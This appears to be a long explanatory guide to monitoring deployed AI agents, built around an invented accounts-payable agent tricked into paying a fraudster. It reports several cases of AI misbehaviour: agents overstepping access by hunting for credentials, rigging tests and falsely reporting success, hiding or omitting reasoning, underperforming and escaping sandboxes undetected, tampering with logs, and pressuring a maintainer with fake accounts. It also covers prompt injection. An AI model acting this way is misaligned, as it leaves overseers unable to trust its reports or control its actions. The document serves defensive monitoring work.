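# Monitoring Deployed AI Agents by Comparing Their Actions with Expected Behaviour

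## What it means to monitor an AI agent from outside

Monitoring an AI agent from outside means running a second system that compares what the agent does with what its operators expect. This system can raise an alarm or stop an action when the two differ. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a survey for the US standards institute NIST, points out that engineers were monitoring live software long before modern AI. It adds that the older tools cover only a small part of what advanced AI systems need, and that the field still lacks settled methods and even a common vocabulary.

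### Agents, tool calls and traces

An agent is an AI model that works through a task by taking actions with software tools, whereas a chatbot answers a question and stops. *Trustworthy agents in practice*, by the AI company Anthropic, describes an agent as planning, acting, observing the result, adjusting, and repeating this cycle until it finishes or needs a person. Anthropic's example is an agent that files receipts from a business trip. It transcribes each photo, picks out the amount and the vendor, chooses a category and submits the claim. If the expense system rejects a hotel bill for exceeding the nightly cap, the agent may ask whether it should fetch the company's expense policy before trying again. A monitor cannot simply check the agent against a fixed list of steps, because nobody scripted that response in advance.

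Each action an agent takes is a tool call, such as running a command, sending a message or making a payment. Its tools determine how much it can affect. Without them, as Anthropic puts it, the model can read the receipt but not file it. Four parts shape an agent's behaviour: the model, its tools, the instructions and guardrails around the model (the "harness"), and the environment, meaning the files, websites and systems within the agent's reach. A weakness in any of the other three can lead a well-trained model to take a bad action. Checking the tool call has the advantage of examining the action after all four parts have shaped it.

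A trace is the time-ordered record of an agent's run: the requests it received, the tool calls it made and the results that came back. Sources differ on whether a trace also includes the model's reasoning. Anthropic's guide to testing agents, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, includes it, while *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) leaves it out and uses monitors that read only messages, tool calls and results. The narrower definition suits monitoring from outside because it separates what the agent did from what it appeared to be thinking.

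### An agent that pays invoices

Take an invented company whose accounts-payable agent handles 1,000 supplier invoices a day. Each invoice takes ten tool calls, one of them a payment, so the agent makes 10,000 calls and 1,000 payments daily. Half of the ten calls are housekeeping, such as opening the mailbox or checking for duplicates. The five that matter look like this for one invoice from a supplier we can call Harlow Paper:

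| Time | Tool call | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 09:14:02 | Read invoice 4471 | Harlow Paper, $8,200, purchase order 3310 |
| 09:14:05 | Look up vendor | Approved vendor, bank account ending 2207 |
| 09:14:09 | Match purchase order 3310 | $8,200, goods received |
| 09:14:15 | Pay $8,200 to account ending 2207 | Payment accepted |
| 09:14:16 | Log "invoice 4471 paid" | Entry saved |

A month later Harlow Paper sends another invoice. This time the mailbox also contains an email, apparently from Harlow's finance office, with new bank details.

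| Time | Tool call | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10:31:40 | Read invoice 4620 | Harlow Paper, $7,900, purchase order 3487 |
| 10:31:44 | Look up vendor | Approved vendor, bank account ending 2207 |
| 10:31:49 | Read email "Our new bank details" | Asks for payment to account ending 9915 |
| 10:31:55 | Change vendor's bank account | Record now shows account ending 9915 |
| 10:31:58 | Match purchase order 3487 | $7,900, goods received |
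| 10:32:04 | Pay $7,900 to account ending 9915 | Payment accepted |
| 10:32:05 | Log "invoice 4620 paid" | Entry saved |

The email was fraudulent, and Harlow Paper never receives the money. But the invoice is genuine, the amount matches the order, and the log entry is true in a sense. Companies lost money this way before they had agents. *Your attacker has an AI assistant too* (Hardy, 2026) describes the human version, in which a real supplier sends a real invoice for the right amount, a convincing email gives a new account number, and nobody phones to check it.

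The payment passes when checked on its own. It even satisfies the sensible rule "pay only the account on file", because the agent had changed the file nine seconds earlier. The problem is in the history, where the account came from an unverified email and no person confirmed it. Kekatos and colleagues note that, in general, a transfer is dangerous "because of where its payee came from", which a monitor can't see from any single call. They cite STAC, a collection of 483 recorded attacks in which each call looks harmless and the harm comes from the sequence. Those attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time.

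### What a monitor adds to testing and to permissions

A monitor is a system separate from the agent that examines the agent's behaviour and can raise an alarm or block an action. It may be a short program that applies rules, a statistical model of normal activity or, as is now common, another AI model. An AI monitor reviews the agent's tool calls and outputs, its written reasoning, or both, according to *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a report from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

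Every monitor also needs a standard of expected behaviour to compare the agent's actions with. This standard can be written rules, a pattern learned from past runs, or what the user authorised. The Harlow case departs from all three. A rule could require a phone call to the vendor before any change of bank account. Past runs would show years of payments to the account ending 2207. The finance team asked the agent to pay invoices, but did not ask it to edit vendor records.

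The company might have found the problem by testing the agent before deployment if someone had thought of that email, but an agent that handles a thousand invoices a day will soon meet cases that no tester imagined. Rao and colleagues give several reasons why tests before release fall short: testers work in controlled settings that leave out much of real use, the same input can produce different behaviour on different runs, and some models have detected that they were being evaluated, so they may behave differently in use.

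Testing still has a major advantage over monitoring, because the tester planted the fraudulent invoice and knows which one it is. Anthropic lists noisy signals and the lack of a known right answer among the weaknesses of monitoring in production. A company therefore needs both testing and monitoring, as well as a way to investigate incidents. *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, divides the oversight of AI into audits before deployment, monitoring during operation and investigation after an incident. Investigators can use the same trace that the monitor checks.

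Permissions work differently because they determine in advance which actions an agent can take. In Anthropic's products, for example, a user can set each action to "always allow", "needs approval" or "block". A recent survey of controls on running agents, *guardscope* (2026), therefore puts access control and behaviour monitoring in separate categories. Where a permission is sufficient, it is usually the better tool. If the company had never given its agent the power to edit bank details, the Harlow fraud would have failed at 10:31:55 without a monitor.

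An agent that pays vendors needs permission to pay them, and that permission allows misdirected payments as well as honest ones. Agents also tend to accumulate permissions that companies used to keep apart. Finance departments commonly have one person edit vendor records and another release payments. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* (2026) warns that an agent with access to email, procurement, accounting and payment systems can undo such controls by combining these permissions in a single identity. A monitor can restore part of that separation, provided it is separate from the agent.

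In practice the methods overlap. For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls made by its customers' agents and found that 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions or human approval. The figure is rough because an AI model classified the calls from limited context.

### Four sources of harmful action

*How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic's account of the monitor for its coding agent, describes four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action. Any of them could explain what the accounts-payable agent did in the Harlow run.

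The agent may have been overeager, meaning that it understood the goal and tried to help but did something the user would not have approved. For example, one of Anthropic's coding agents hit a login error during a task and, without asking, began searching configuration files for other credentials. In accounts payable, an overeager agent might see that an invoice is due today and update the bank details itself, although that is a clerk's job.

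The agent may have made an honest mistake about what its action would affect. Anthropic gives the examples of an agent that mistakes a shared resource for a test copy, or someone else's code branch for its own. Here the agent might wrongly believe that a clerk had already checked the new account.

A prompt injection may have hijacked the agent. Prompt injections are instructions hidden in material an agent reads, meant to redirect it. For example, an email to the accounts department might contain a passage addressed to the agent, ordering it to change the record and pay at once. Hijacking is close to an honest mistake in this example. An email that merely lies about a bank account deceives the agent as it would deceive a clerk, while an injection is meant to replace the source of the agent's orders.

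Or the model may have been pursuing a goal of its own and used the email as a pretext for moving money. In the period of its Claude 4.6 models, Anthropic wrote that it did not see this in practice, though it tests every model for it. But in a more recent UK AISI report, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues warn that developers cannot yet guarantee that agents will behave as intended, and point to recent incidents in which agents did not, including one during the institute's own testing.

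A monitor of actions does not have to distinguish between these four explanations, because they all produce the same two calls in the same order, a change of bank account and then a payment to it. It can catch all four by checking whether anyone has confirmed the new account with Harlow Paper by some route other than the email. If nobody has, the payment should wait. Anthropic takes the same approach. It tuned its monitor on cases of overeagerness and honest mistakes because those were the cases it had, but the defence is to block the action whatever its cause. Blocking by action avoids having to establish motives, which is hard even in people, and the tool call is already recorded in the trace.

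Monitoring only an agent's actions has limits. The right response to an alarm depends on the cause, since clearer instructions may correct an overeager agent but will do little against a hijacked one. An agent with its own goal might also adapt to the monitor, which an agent that has made a mistake has no reason to do. And some harmful plans may consist entirely of actions that look fine. Anthropic concedes that a monitor without access to the agent's reasoning would miss these plans, and treats reading the model's chain of thought (the reasoning text it writes before it acts or answers) as a complement to monitoring actions.

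### Stopping an action or finding it later

A blocking monitor checks an action before it runs and can stop it. In the example, it would hold the $7,900 at 10:32:04, before the bank received the instruction. An after-the-fact monitor reviews actions already carried out. It might read the day's traces at midnight and find the changed account, but the company would then have to ask the bank for its money back.

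How much that difference matters depends on whether anyone can undo the action. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* lists financial transactions as irreversible, along with deleting data and sending communications. It recommends the strongest controls where actions are irreversible, the stakes are high, and the agent has wide freedom to choose and combine its tools. Averages across agents understate how often the accounts-payable agent acts irreversibly. At least 10% of its tool calls are irreversible, since every tenth call is a payment, whereas only 0.8% of those in Anthropic's sample looked irreversible. Nearly half of that sample came from software engineering, where people can often restore an earlier version.

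Blocking slows the agent down, because each action has to wait for the check, and a mistaken block holds up legitimate work. Two rates describe how often a monitor errs. The false positive rate is the share of harmless actions that the monitor flags. If it flags 20 of 1,000 harmless payments, the rate is 2%. The miss rate, or false negative rate, is the share of harmful actions that the monitor lets through. If criminals try the Harlow trick 50 times in a year and the monitor lets 5 of the payments through, the rate is 10%.

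The miss rate and the false positive rate mean little without each other. A monitor that blocked every payment would have a miss rate of zero, but it would also block every legitimate payment to the company's suppliers. The number of false alarms also depends on how many actions the monitor checks. At a 2% false positive rate, someone would have to investigate about 20 false alarms if it checked the day's 1,000 payments, and about 200 if it checked all 10,000 calls.

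Someone building such a monitor must therefore make a series of decisions, each of which constrains the next. They first decide what evidence about the agent to trust and how the company should record it. They then decide what behaviour the company expects and in what form it can state those expectations. Next, they choose which system should make the comparison, how to tell whether it works, and how readily it should raise an alarm. Finally, they decide which actions must wait for a check and who responds to an alarm.

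## Why the agent's own account cannot be relied on

An agent's own account is the easiest evidence to collect of what it did, since the agent writes one anyway. Suppose the accounts-payable agent had ended the second Harlow run with the message "I verified the bank details and paid invoice 4620." The trace contains no such check, but a monitor that relied on the message would have allowed the $7,900 payment.

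An agent can give an account of its actions in three places. In its final report, it tells the user what it did. In a justification, it argues that a particular action was right, or at least allowed. It writes its chain of thought earlier, mostly to work out what to do next. All three can mislead a monitor, but the chain of thought is also some of the best evidence available, and a monitor that ignores it will miss things.

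### False reports and bad excuses

Asking an agent whether it misbehaved works poorly. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes tests in which a model must find a hidden string of characters by breaking into simulated systems, under rules that limit what it may attack. An AI monitor checked each run for rule-breaking, and staff checked the monitor against cases of cheating they had found by hand. Every model attempted to cheat in some runs. The models did not reliably admit it when the institute asked whether they had done anything prohibited or suspicious, and they described the cheating as wrong less than half the time.

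Some models acknowledged the action but described it as permitted, which the institute thinks may reflect a misunderstanding. So a false report need not be a lie. The accounts-payable agent might write "I verified the bank details" because it compared the account number in the email with the one in the vendor record, even though they matched only because it had just copied the number from the email into the record.

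Other reports from agents are harder to excuse. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a study by Guan, Wang and colleagues from the AI company OpenAI, describes a programming task that was impossible to complete honestly. In one run, the model rigged the tests and told the user that it had implemented the fix. The researchers also asked models follow-up questions after they had finished a task, such as whether they had done "something sketchy". According to OpenAI's summary of the study, *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), this helped monitors more when they could read the model's reasoning about the follow-up question than when they saw only its reply. OpenAI concludes that models are not forthcoming with users.

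An agent's justification for an action is harder to check than its report of what it did. If the agent says "I verified the bank details", a monitor can check that against the trace. If it says "The email came from Harlow's finance office and the invoice is due today", that might be true without giving the agent authority to change the record. An AI monitor has to judge whether such an argument justifies the action, and a capable agent can make the argument persuasive.

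An agent can justify harmful actions with bad arguments. In July 2026, during a UK AISI cybersecurity test, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer into accepting it (AISI, 2026). No real-world harm resulted. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated re-creation of the test. The model frequently concluded, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The paper reports similar results for other companies' models.

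A monitor that accepted the agent's claim that the people were simulated would have approved the attack. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat the bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation. Anthropic went further and removed the agent's messages from the input to its coding agent's monitor.

### Reasoning that is missing, wrong or trained to look innocent

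The chain of thought deserves more trust than a report because it serves a different purpose. According to OpenAI, training rewards a reasoning model for good answers and does not punish what it writes on the way, so the model has little reason to make its reasoning look good. A model can also do only so much computation before it produces the next piece of text, so on hard problems it may have to work through a long series of dependent steps in its written reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by Korbak and colleagues, applies this argument to the most severe risks, such as sophisticated cyberattacks, which probably need a lot of planning.

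An agent needs hardly any reasoning to misdirect a supplier's payment. For actions this simple, a monitor that reads the agent's reasoning depends on the model's propensity to write down its thoughts. Korbak and colleagues consider this kind of monitoring less robust than monitoring actions that require written reasoning, though it can still catch misbehaviour that would otherwise go unnoticed.

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) sets out five conditions for monitoring a model's chain of thought to work. The reasoning must exist and be necessary for complex work. People must be able to read it. It must reflect the computation the model performed. The monitor must catch the harm that the reasoning reveals. Reading the reasoning must also add something to what the actions show.

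The first condition already fails in some runs. In UK AISI's cheating tests, models often wrote no reasoning about the cheating. Anthropic's Opus 4.7, which decides how much to reason before each action, rarely wrote any reasoning for the action that broke the rules. In other runs, a model considered whether a step would be cheating and then took it anyway. A monitor could use that reasoning, but the tests show that it may not be there.

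An agent's written reasoning can also be inaccurate. Guan and colleagues argue that this matters less than it seems, because a monitor only has to predict what the agent is doing and does not need a complete account of how the model reached its decision. This is reasonable when the text contains something incriminating, but it helps much less when the text does not, because an incomplete account may have omitted the evidence the monitor needed.

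Training can make innocent-looking reasoning useless as evidence of good behaviour. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and the training process strengthens whatever led to a high score. If the developer also lowers the score whenever the reasoning mentions cheating, the model can recover its score either by no longer cheating or by cheating without mentioning it. Davies and Bearman, citing experiments by Baker and colleagues, warn that such penalties push models to hide bad intentions instead of changing the behaviour. Guan and colleagues deliberately applied this kind of pressure to see whether their tests would detect the damage, and the tests did. Less direct pressure may have a similar effect. For instance, a limit on the length of the reasoning encourages a model to leave things out.

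The same reasoning applies to monitors of actions. If a company retrained its payment agent on the monitor's alarms, the agent might learn to stop paying unverified accounts, or it might learn which unverified payments raise no alarm. Repeatedly rewriting the agent's instructions until the alarms stop carries a milder form of the same risk. A company that does either needs a second monitor, which played no part in the changes, to find out whether the agent has stopped making unverified payments or only avoids the alarms.

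### The UK AI Security Institute's results of December 2026

In December 2026, Taylor and colleagues reported that many of the properties that make agents monitorable were weakening, some faster than UK AISI had expected. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese technology news report on the study, gives the main figures.

One experiment measured how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems estimated to take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models solved problems estimated to take such a student at most about 6 minutes. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* finds a similar range, probably 15 to 40 minutes, on a different set of tasks, but this estimate is rough because Astra solved so many of them. The researchers who created those tasks had predicted, using data up to April 2026, that models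 could pass 7 minutes by 2028.

Skill at mathematics only loosely predicts skill at planning a theft. Still, the result weakens the argument that a model must write down any complicated thought, and no part of the Harlow fraud would take a student 40 minutes to think of.

The institute also told models to leave specified content out of their reasoning. Recent models managed this better than earlier ones, but did so less reliably when the reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words, so reading the reasoning may still help monitors on long tasks.

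The last experiment tested an action-only monitor, which sees an agent's tool calls and outputs but not its reasoning. Researchers had models try to break out of simulated sandboxes, which are closed environments that limit what a program can access and do. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without triggering an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The figure was 32% for a newer model, identified by the institute only as DERWENT, a code name.

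The 45% excludes runs in which the model refused to try, and Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of its runs. If it made an attempt in all the others, it escaped undetected in about 16% of runs overall. The 45% is also not the monitor's miss rate, because the other 55% may include attempts that failed as well as those the monitor caught. A model could therefore raise the figure just by becoming better at escaping. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex operations, which is encouraging for anyone guarding a well-built system, but the Harlow fraud took two simple calls.

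None of these experiments measured ordinary use. The institute tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off. It instructed the models to hide parts of their reasoning and reported no data on how often models do so unprompted. The models may also have behaved differently because they suspected they were being tested. In 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. In OpenAI's own tests, agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once they knew they were being monitored.

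The results therefore show what recent models can do when instructed, but not how often a payment agent would do it. Two of the experiments give reason to distrust the chain of thought, while the third gives reason to distrust a monitor that reads only actions.

### The case for reading the chain of thought

The best evidence in favour of reading the chain of thought comes from Guan and colleagues, who built 13 evaluations spanning 24 test environments. They gave the same monitor, usually OpenAI's GPT-5 Thinking, three different views of an agent's behaviour: only the chain of thought, only the actions (which here included tool results and the agent's final answer), or everything.

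Each monitor's score was its true positive rate multiplied by its true negative rate. The true positive rate is the share of cases with the behaviour in question that the monitor flags, and the true negative rate is the share of cases without it that the monitor leaves unflagged. A monitor that misses 10% of harmful payments and flags 2% of harmless ones would score 0.90 × 0.98, or about 0.88. A monitor that flags cases at random with probability *p* scores *p*(1 − *p*), which reaches its maximum of 0.25 when *p* is 0.5. A monitor therefore has to score above 0.25 to outperform the best random flagging.

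Multiplying the two rates gives a score of zero to a monitor that flags everything or nothing. Plain accuracy would be misleading because, if one payment in 1,000 were fraudulent, a monitor that never raised an alarm would be right 99.9% of the time. The score also stays the same when the behaviour becomes rarer, so researchers can use it to compare models that misbehave at different rates. However, it does not reflect how many false alarms a company would face. With both rates at 0.99 the score is 0.98, yet at one fraud per 1,000 payments there would be about ten false alarms for every real one.

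On this measure, the action-only monitors did only moderately well. Monitors that read only the chain of thought did clearly better, whether the agent reasoned briefly or at length, and monitors that read everything generally did best. Agents that reasoned for longer were usually easier to monitor. Letting the monitor reason for longer also helped, and helped more when it had access to the agent's reasoning.

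Some of this advantage comes from the choice of tests. In several of them, the monitor had to work out why an agent gave an answer, for example whether a hint had influenced it or which theorem it had used. Actions and final answers contain little evidence of that. Confirming Harlow's bank account is an event, so a good trace can show whether anyone did it. But the evaluations also included sabotage and rigged software tests, and OpenAI reports that reading the chain of thought was substantially more effective in almost every setting, so the choice of tests does not fully explain the result. It is unknown how large the advantage would be for a payment agent.

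A company can measure this for its own agent by running the same monitor over the same traces twice, once with the agent's reasoning hidden and once with it visible. *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), by the independent evaluation group METR, makes this kind of comparison.

OpenAI said that its chain-of-thought monitor would probably have caught the agents involved in a hacking incident at the AI company Hugging Face if the monitor had been running at the time. Davies and Bearman, who report this, call the incident arguably the most significant publicly acknowledged case of unsanctioned activity by AI agents.

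Guan and colleagues studied models of the GPT-5 generation and found no particular cause for worry in the trends up to then. Later models are harder to monitor. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, states that Astra is less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to write incriminating information in its chain of thought, and better at controlling what it writes there. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without being detected, and it sometimes got past the company's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. Most of the evidence of evasion comes from such adversarial tests, but *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes a passage from the system card saying that monitorability also declined in OpenAI's standard evaluations.

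Other developers report the same trend. Davies and Bearman quote Google DeepMind describing Gemini 4 Argon as "more challenging" to monitor than past models, though its reasoning remains legible and informative. They also note similar concerns from Anthropic about its most powerful models. The developers rely mainly on their own private tests, so nobody can yet rank these models properly.

A decline of this kind also makes a drop in flags for misbehaviour harder to interpret. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI interprets this as a sign of better alignment, and its other tests support that interpretation. But a model that reveals less in its reasoning would also receive fewer flags from any monitor that relies on that reasoning.

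OpenAI still uses the method. It monitors every use of Astra that involves tools, and internally its monitors read the full record of a run, including the chain of thought. Customers also have some influence over how easy an agent is to monitor. Guan and colleagues found that a smaller model set to reason for longer can nearly match a larger one that reasons briefly, while being much easier to monitor. They call the extra computing cost and slight loss of ability a "monitorability tax". This trade-off may be worthwhile for an agent that pays invoices, since most invoices are routine.

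### Using words only against the agent

A rule that takes account of both sets of findings would allow monitors to use an agent's words as evidence against it, but not as grounds for clearing it.

An example with invented numbers shows why the asymmetry makes sense. Suppose the agent writes "I verified the bank details" in 95% of harmless runs and 95% of harmful ones. Reading that sentence should not change the monitor's estimate of the odds of harm. But if an admission such as "nobody has confirmed this account" appears in 30% of harmful runs and 0.2% of harmless ones, seeing it multiplies those odds by 150.

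Strictly speaking, the absence of an admission must then count slightly in the agent's favour. With these numbers, it multiplies the odds of harm by 0.70 ÷ 0.998, or about 0.7. This is weak reassurance, and it gets weaker as fewer harmful runs contain an admission. If only 5% did, the factor would be about 0.95. The rule ignores this evidence, but very little is lost.

In the Harlow case, the monitor should treat the agent's statement "I verified the bank details" as a claim to check against records. If a clerk phoned Harlow Paper and recorded the call in a system the agent cannot edit, the monitor should release the payment, whether or not the agent mentioned the call. If there is no such record, the monitor should hold the payment and treat the unsupported claim as a warning, because the agent either misunderstands what verification means or has reported something that did not happen.

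The rule is hard to enforce inside a single AI monitor that reads everything, because nobody can guarantee that a reassuring sentence will not sway it. A safer design uses two monitors. The first sees the actions and external records and decides whether to pass the payment. The second reads the agent's words and can only add an alarm, so the pair catches everything the first would catch alone. If the first monitor misses 5 of 50 frauds and the second catches 2 of those, the miss rate falls from 10% to 6%. However, the second monitor can also add false alarms. If the first flags 2% of harmless payments and the second flags 1%, the company could face as many as 30 false alarms a day on its 1,000 payments, compared with about 20 from the first monitor alone.

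This design gives up part of what made the chain of thought useful, because good reasoning can show that an odd-looking action was harmless. The score used by Guan and colleagues rewards a monitor for recognising such actions as harmless. But they note that their monitors' true negative rates were often close to 1 already, so the score mostly reflected how much misbehaviour the monitors caught. This suggests that most of the benefit of reading the chain of thought comes from exposing bad actions, and this design keeps that benefit.

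What an agent writes can also make it look guilty when it has done nothing wrong. UK AISI saw models consider cheating and then decide against it. The accounts-payable agent might write "I could update the account myself, but a clerk should do that", and then ask a clerk. A monitor searching for suspicious phrases would flag the first half of that sentence. The second monitor should therefore compare the agent's words with what it did next, and people should investigate an alarm before concluding that the agent did wrong.

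The larger drawback is that somebody has to create the independent evidence. Suppose 5 of the day's 1,000 payments go to recently changed accounts and a clerk needs ten minutes to confirm each one by phone. The calls take 50 minutes a day, which a company that trusted the agent would save. The checks will also delay some honest suppliers, including any whose details a clerk confirmed but forgot to record. This is a small burden for payments, which the company may never get back. But for an agent that drafts internal memos, requiring the same proof would be more trouble than most of its mistakes.

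The rule works least well where the agent's actions contain no evidence either way. If the agent were deliberately careless in looking for duplicate invoices, the trace would show an ordinary search that found nothing. The company could not rely on the agent's word that it had searched properly, but would have no record to check that claim against. Astra's undetected underperformance in OpenAI's tests is a problem of this kind. In such cases, an admission in the chain of thought may be the only evidence a monitor gets.

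Records can also be unreliable. 凤凰网科技 reports that OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with the logs of their own runs and to weaken the monitoring of internal work. In those cases the agents' reasoning stayed transparent, and METR found no evidence that they successfully tampered with it.

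## Recording what the agent did

A monitor can compare only recorded actions, and the record can be trusted only if the agent could not have changed it. Both conditions depend heavily on where the recording happens.

### Four places to record an action

The fraudulent $7,900 payment could leave a record in four places: the agent's own software, which issues the tool call; a gateway (a server between the agent and its tools), which may pass the call on; the operating system, which opens the network connection; and the bank, which receives the instruction.

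| Where | What it records about the payment | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's software | Tool, amount, account and task | The effects of programs that the agent starts |
| Gateway | The full request and the reply | Actions that take another route |
| Operating system | Programs run, files opened, servers contacted | The amount, the payee and the task |
| Bank | The instruction as it arrived | The invoice, the email and the changed vendor record |

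*AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of what the agent's own software does not record. An agent checking a list of citations follows an instruction to run a helper script. The script uploads the user's private login keys to an outside server, then does the expected checking. The agent's log contains only one command, which finished successfully, but the operating system's record shows the script opening the keys and contacting the server. Similarly, if a script tidied the vendor list and also replaced a few bank accounts, the payment agent's log would show only that the script ran successfully.

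*guardscope*, a framework for measuring which of an agent's actions a control checks, shows how much a control can cover from each position. It lists 15 routes by which an agent's action can take effect and compares eight set-ups, from no control to a control in the operating system's core (the kernel). A plain gateway is certain to cover only one route, calls to tools over the web. Controls inside the agent's software cover five, and a control in the kernel could cover 13. The kernel control would miss work that stays in the agent software's own memory and, in some set-ups, jobs that the agent hands to a scheduler to run later.

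Those figures come from analysis of the designs. *guardscope* also replayed 15 fixed actions across four of the routes, while a separate sensor in the kernel recorded what happened. An action counted as covered if it passed through a control, though the control might still have made the wrong decision about it. A gateway combined with the agent software's own permission checks covered all seven tool calls. The other eight actions, such as writing a file or opening a network connection directly, took effect without any check. ActPlane, a control in the kernel, covered seven of those eight but none of the tool calls, far fewer actions than its position allows. On these results, all three controls together would have covered 14 of the 15 actions, although *guardscope* did not test that combination.

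The kernel's record also doesn't show which account a payment goes to, because the connection to the bank's server looks the same whether the money goes to the account ending 2207 or the one ending 9915. A gateway is therefore the most useful single place to record the accounts-payable agent's actions, provided that every payment goes through it. The company can check this by comparing the gateway's log with its bank statement. If the gateway logged 1,000 payments and the bank made 1,001, one bypassed the gateway.

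The agent cannot alter the bank's record either. But if several agents share one login, the bank cannot tell which of them sent an instruction, or even whether an agent sent it. GovAI's *Visibility into AI Agents* proposes attaching identifiers so that a receiving service can tell when it is dealing with an agent. Giving each agent its own login would partly serve the same purpose.

### What the operating system's record adds

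AgentSpy, a system built by Bühler and colleagues, runs an agent inside an isolated virtual machine. It records the programs, files and servers used by the agent and by every program the agent starts, without needing the agent's cooperation.

The researchers had three models attempt 77 tasks, three times each. In 88 combinations of task and model, all three runs passed the tests, so anyone who checked only the results would have found nothing wrong. Two of the researchers then read AgentSpy's reports on those runs. In 16 of the 88 combinations (18%), at least one run included activity unrelated to the task, most often a visit to an online service. In six, the agent read the files that contained the grading tests. In 15, it reached the right answer without some or all of the guidance supplied for the task.

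In a separate security test, Bühler and colleagues hid malicious instructions in the guidance for 25 runs and left another 25 clean. The agent carried out the hidden action 18 times, and AgentSpy's fixed rules caught 14 of those. In all four misses, the agent changed a setting in a folder it had permission to edit, and the change would do harm only when a later action relied on it. The change to Harlow's bank account was the same kind of change, so recording at a lower level would not by itself have exposed it.

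AgentSpy raised no alarms in the 32 runs where the agent did nothing malicious. This is encouraging, but with so few runs, the real false positive rate could still be as high as about 9%, which would mean 90 false alarms on a day's 1,000 payments. Recording did not measurably slow the agents, but with only ten runs per condition, the researchers could have detected only a large slowdown.

### What each entry should contain

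A later comparison can use only the details that the record kept. For the change of bank account at 10:31:55, a useful entry would look like this:

| Field | Example | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Payables agent 3 | Telling apart agents that run the same software |
| Task | Pay invoice 4620 | Seeing that nobody asked for a change to vendor records |
| Authorising person | None | Seeing that no clerk approved the change |
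| Exact arguments | Harlow Paper, from account ending 2207 to account ending 9915 | Matching the new account to the later payment |
| Result | Record updated | Telling a completed change from a failed attempt |
| Time | 10:31:55 | Placing the change nine seconds before the payment |
| Links to other agents | Started by the invoice scheduler; started none | Following work that one agent hands to another |

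Existing tools for observing agents are worst at recording who authorised an action. *Auditable Agents* (2026) finds that the usual observation tools do not address who was responsible for an action, or what protects the record from modification. Longer logs don't fix this. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) distinguishes a trace, which records an event, from accountability evidence, which connects the event to a policy, a responsible person and a procedure for challenging it.

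Le Fil IA's *Il faut d'urgence surveiller en temps réel les actions des agents d'IA* (2026) reports a study that found that the four most widely used software frameworks for building agents lacked lasting agent identifiers and records of which people had approved which tasks. The article is an AI-written French summary of an opinion piece in MIT Technology Review. It names neither the study nor the frameworks, so it is weak evidence by itself.

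According to *Right to History* (2026), the agent system AIOS keeps no audit log, and the LangGraph framework's function for pausing an agent leaves no verifiable history. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) concludes that existing frameworks' logs are not good enough to reconstruct and attribute an agent's actions afterwards. A company that wants a record of who approved a change of bank account will probably have to add that field to the log itself.

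Recording everything can also cost too much. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) argue in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take* that it would be impractical for a bank whose agents sign up new clients to store and process every model call, reasoning step and tool call. They recommend heavier monitoring where the stakes are higher, and a shared format for traces with built-in privacy protections. Those protections also matter for the clerks whose approvals appear in the log.

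Tool calls alone take up little space. If each entry needs 2 kilobytes, the payment agent's 10,000 calls fill 20 megabytes a day, or about 7 gigabytes a year. The operating system produces far more events, so AgentSpy keeps its logs manageable by leaving out frequent events that don't name a file, program or server. Sampling also saves space, and Srikumar and Nguyen mention that network engineers may log one packet in every 1,000. At that rate the company would record only one payment a day, so it should log every payment and save space elsewhere.

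### Keeping the record out of the agent's reach

If the log is an ordinary file on the agent's machine, the agent may be able to edit it. To prevent this, a separate process, preferably on another machine, usually writes the entries under an account the agent cannot use. The storage should be append-only, so it accepts new entries but refuses changes to old ones. A hash chain then makes any alteration visible by giving each entry a hash, which is a short fingerprint computed from the entry and the previous hash.

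In a toy version, each entry's number is the last four digits of the bank account plus the staff number of the clerk who approved the action, or plus zero if nobody did. To get the entry's fingerprint, we multiply the previous fingerprint by 7, add the entry's number and keep the last three digits. For the first entry, the previous fingerprint is zero.

| Entry | Calculation | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|
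| Look up vendor: account 2207 | 7 × 0 + 2,207 = 2,207 | 207 |
| Change account to 9915; approved by: nobody | 7 × 207 + 9,915 = 11,364 | 364 |
| Pay account 9915 | 7 × 364 + 9,915 = 12,463 | 463 |

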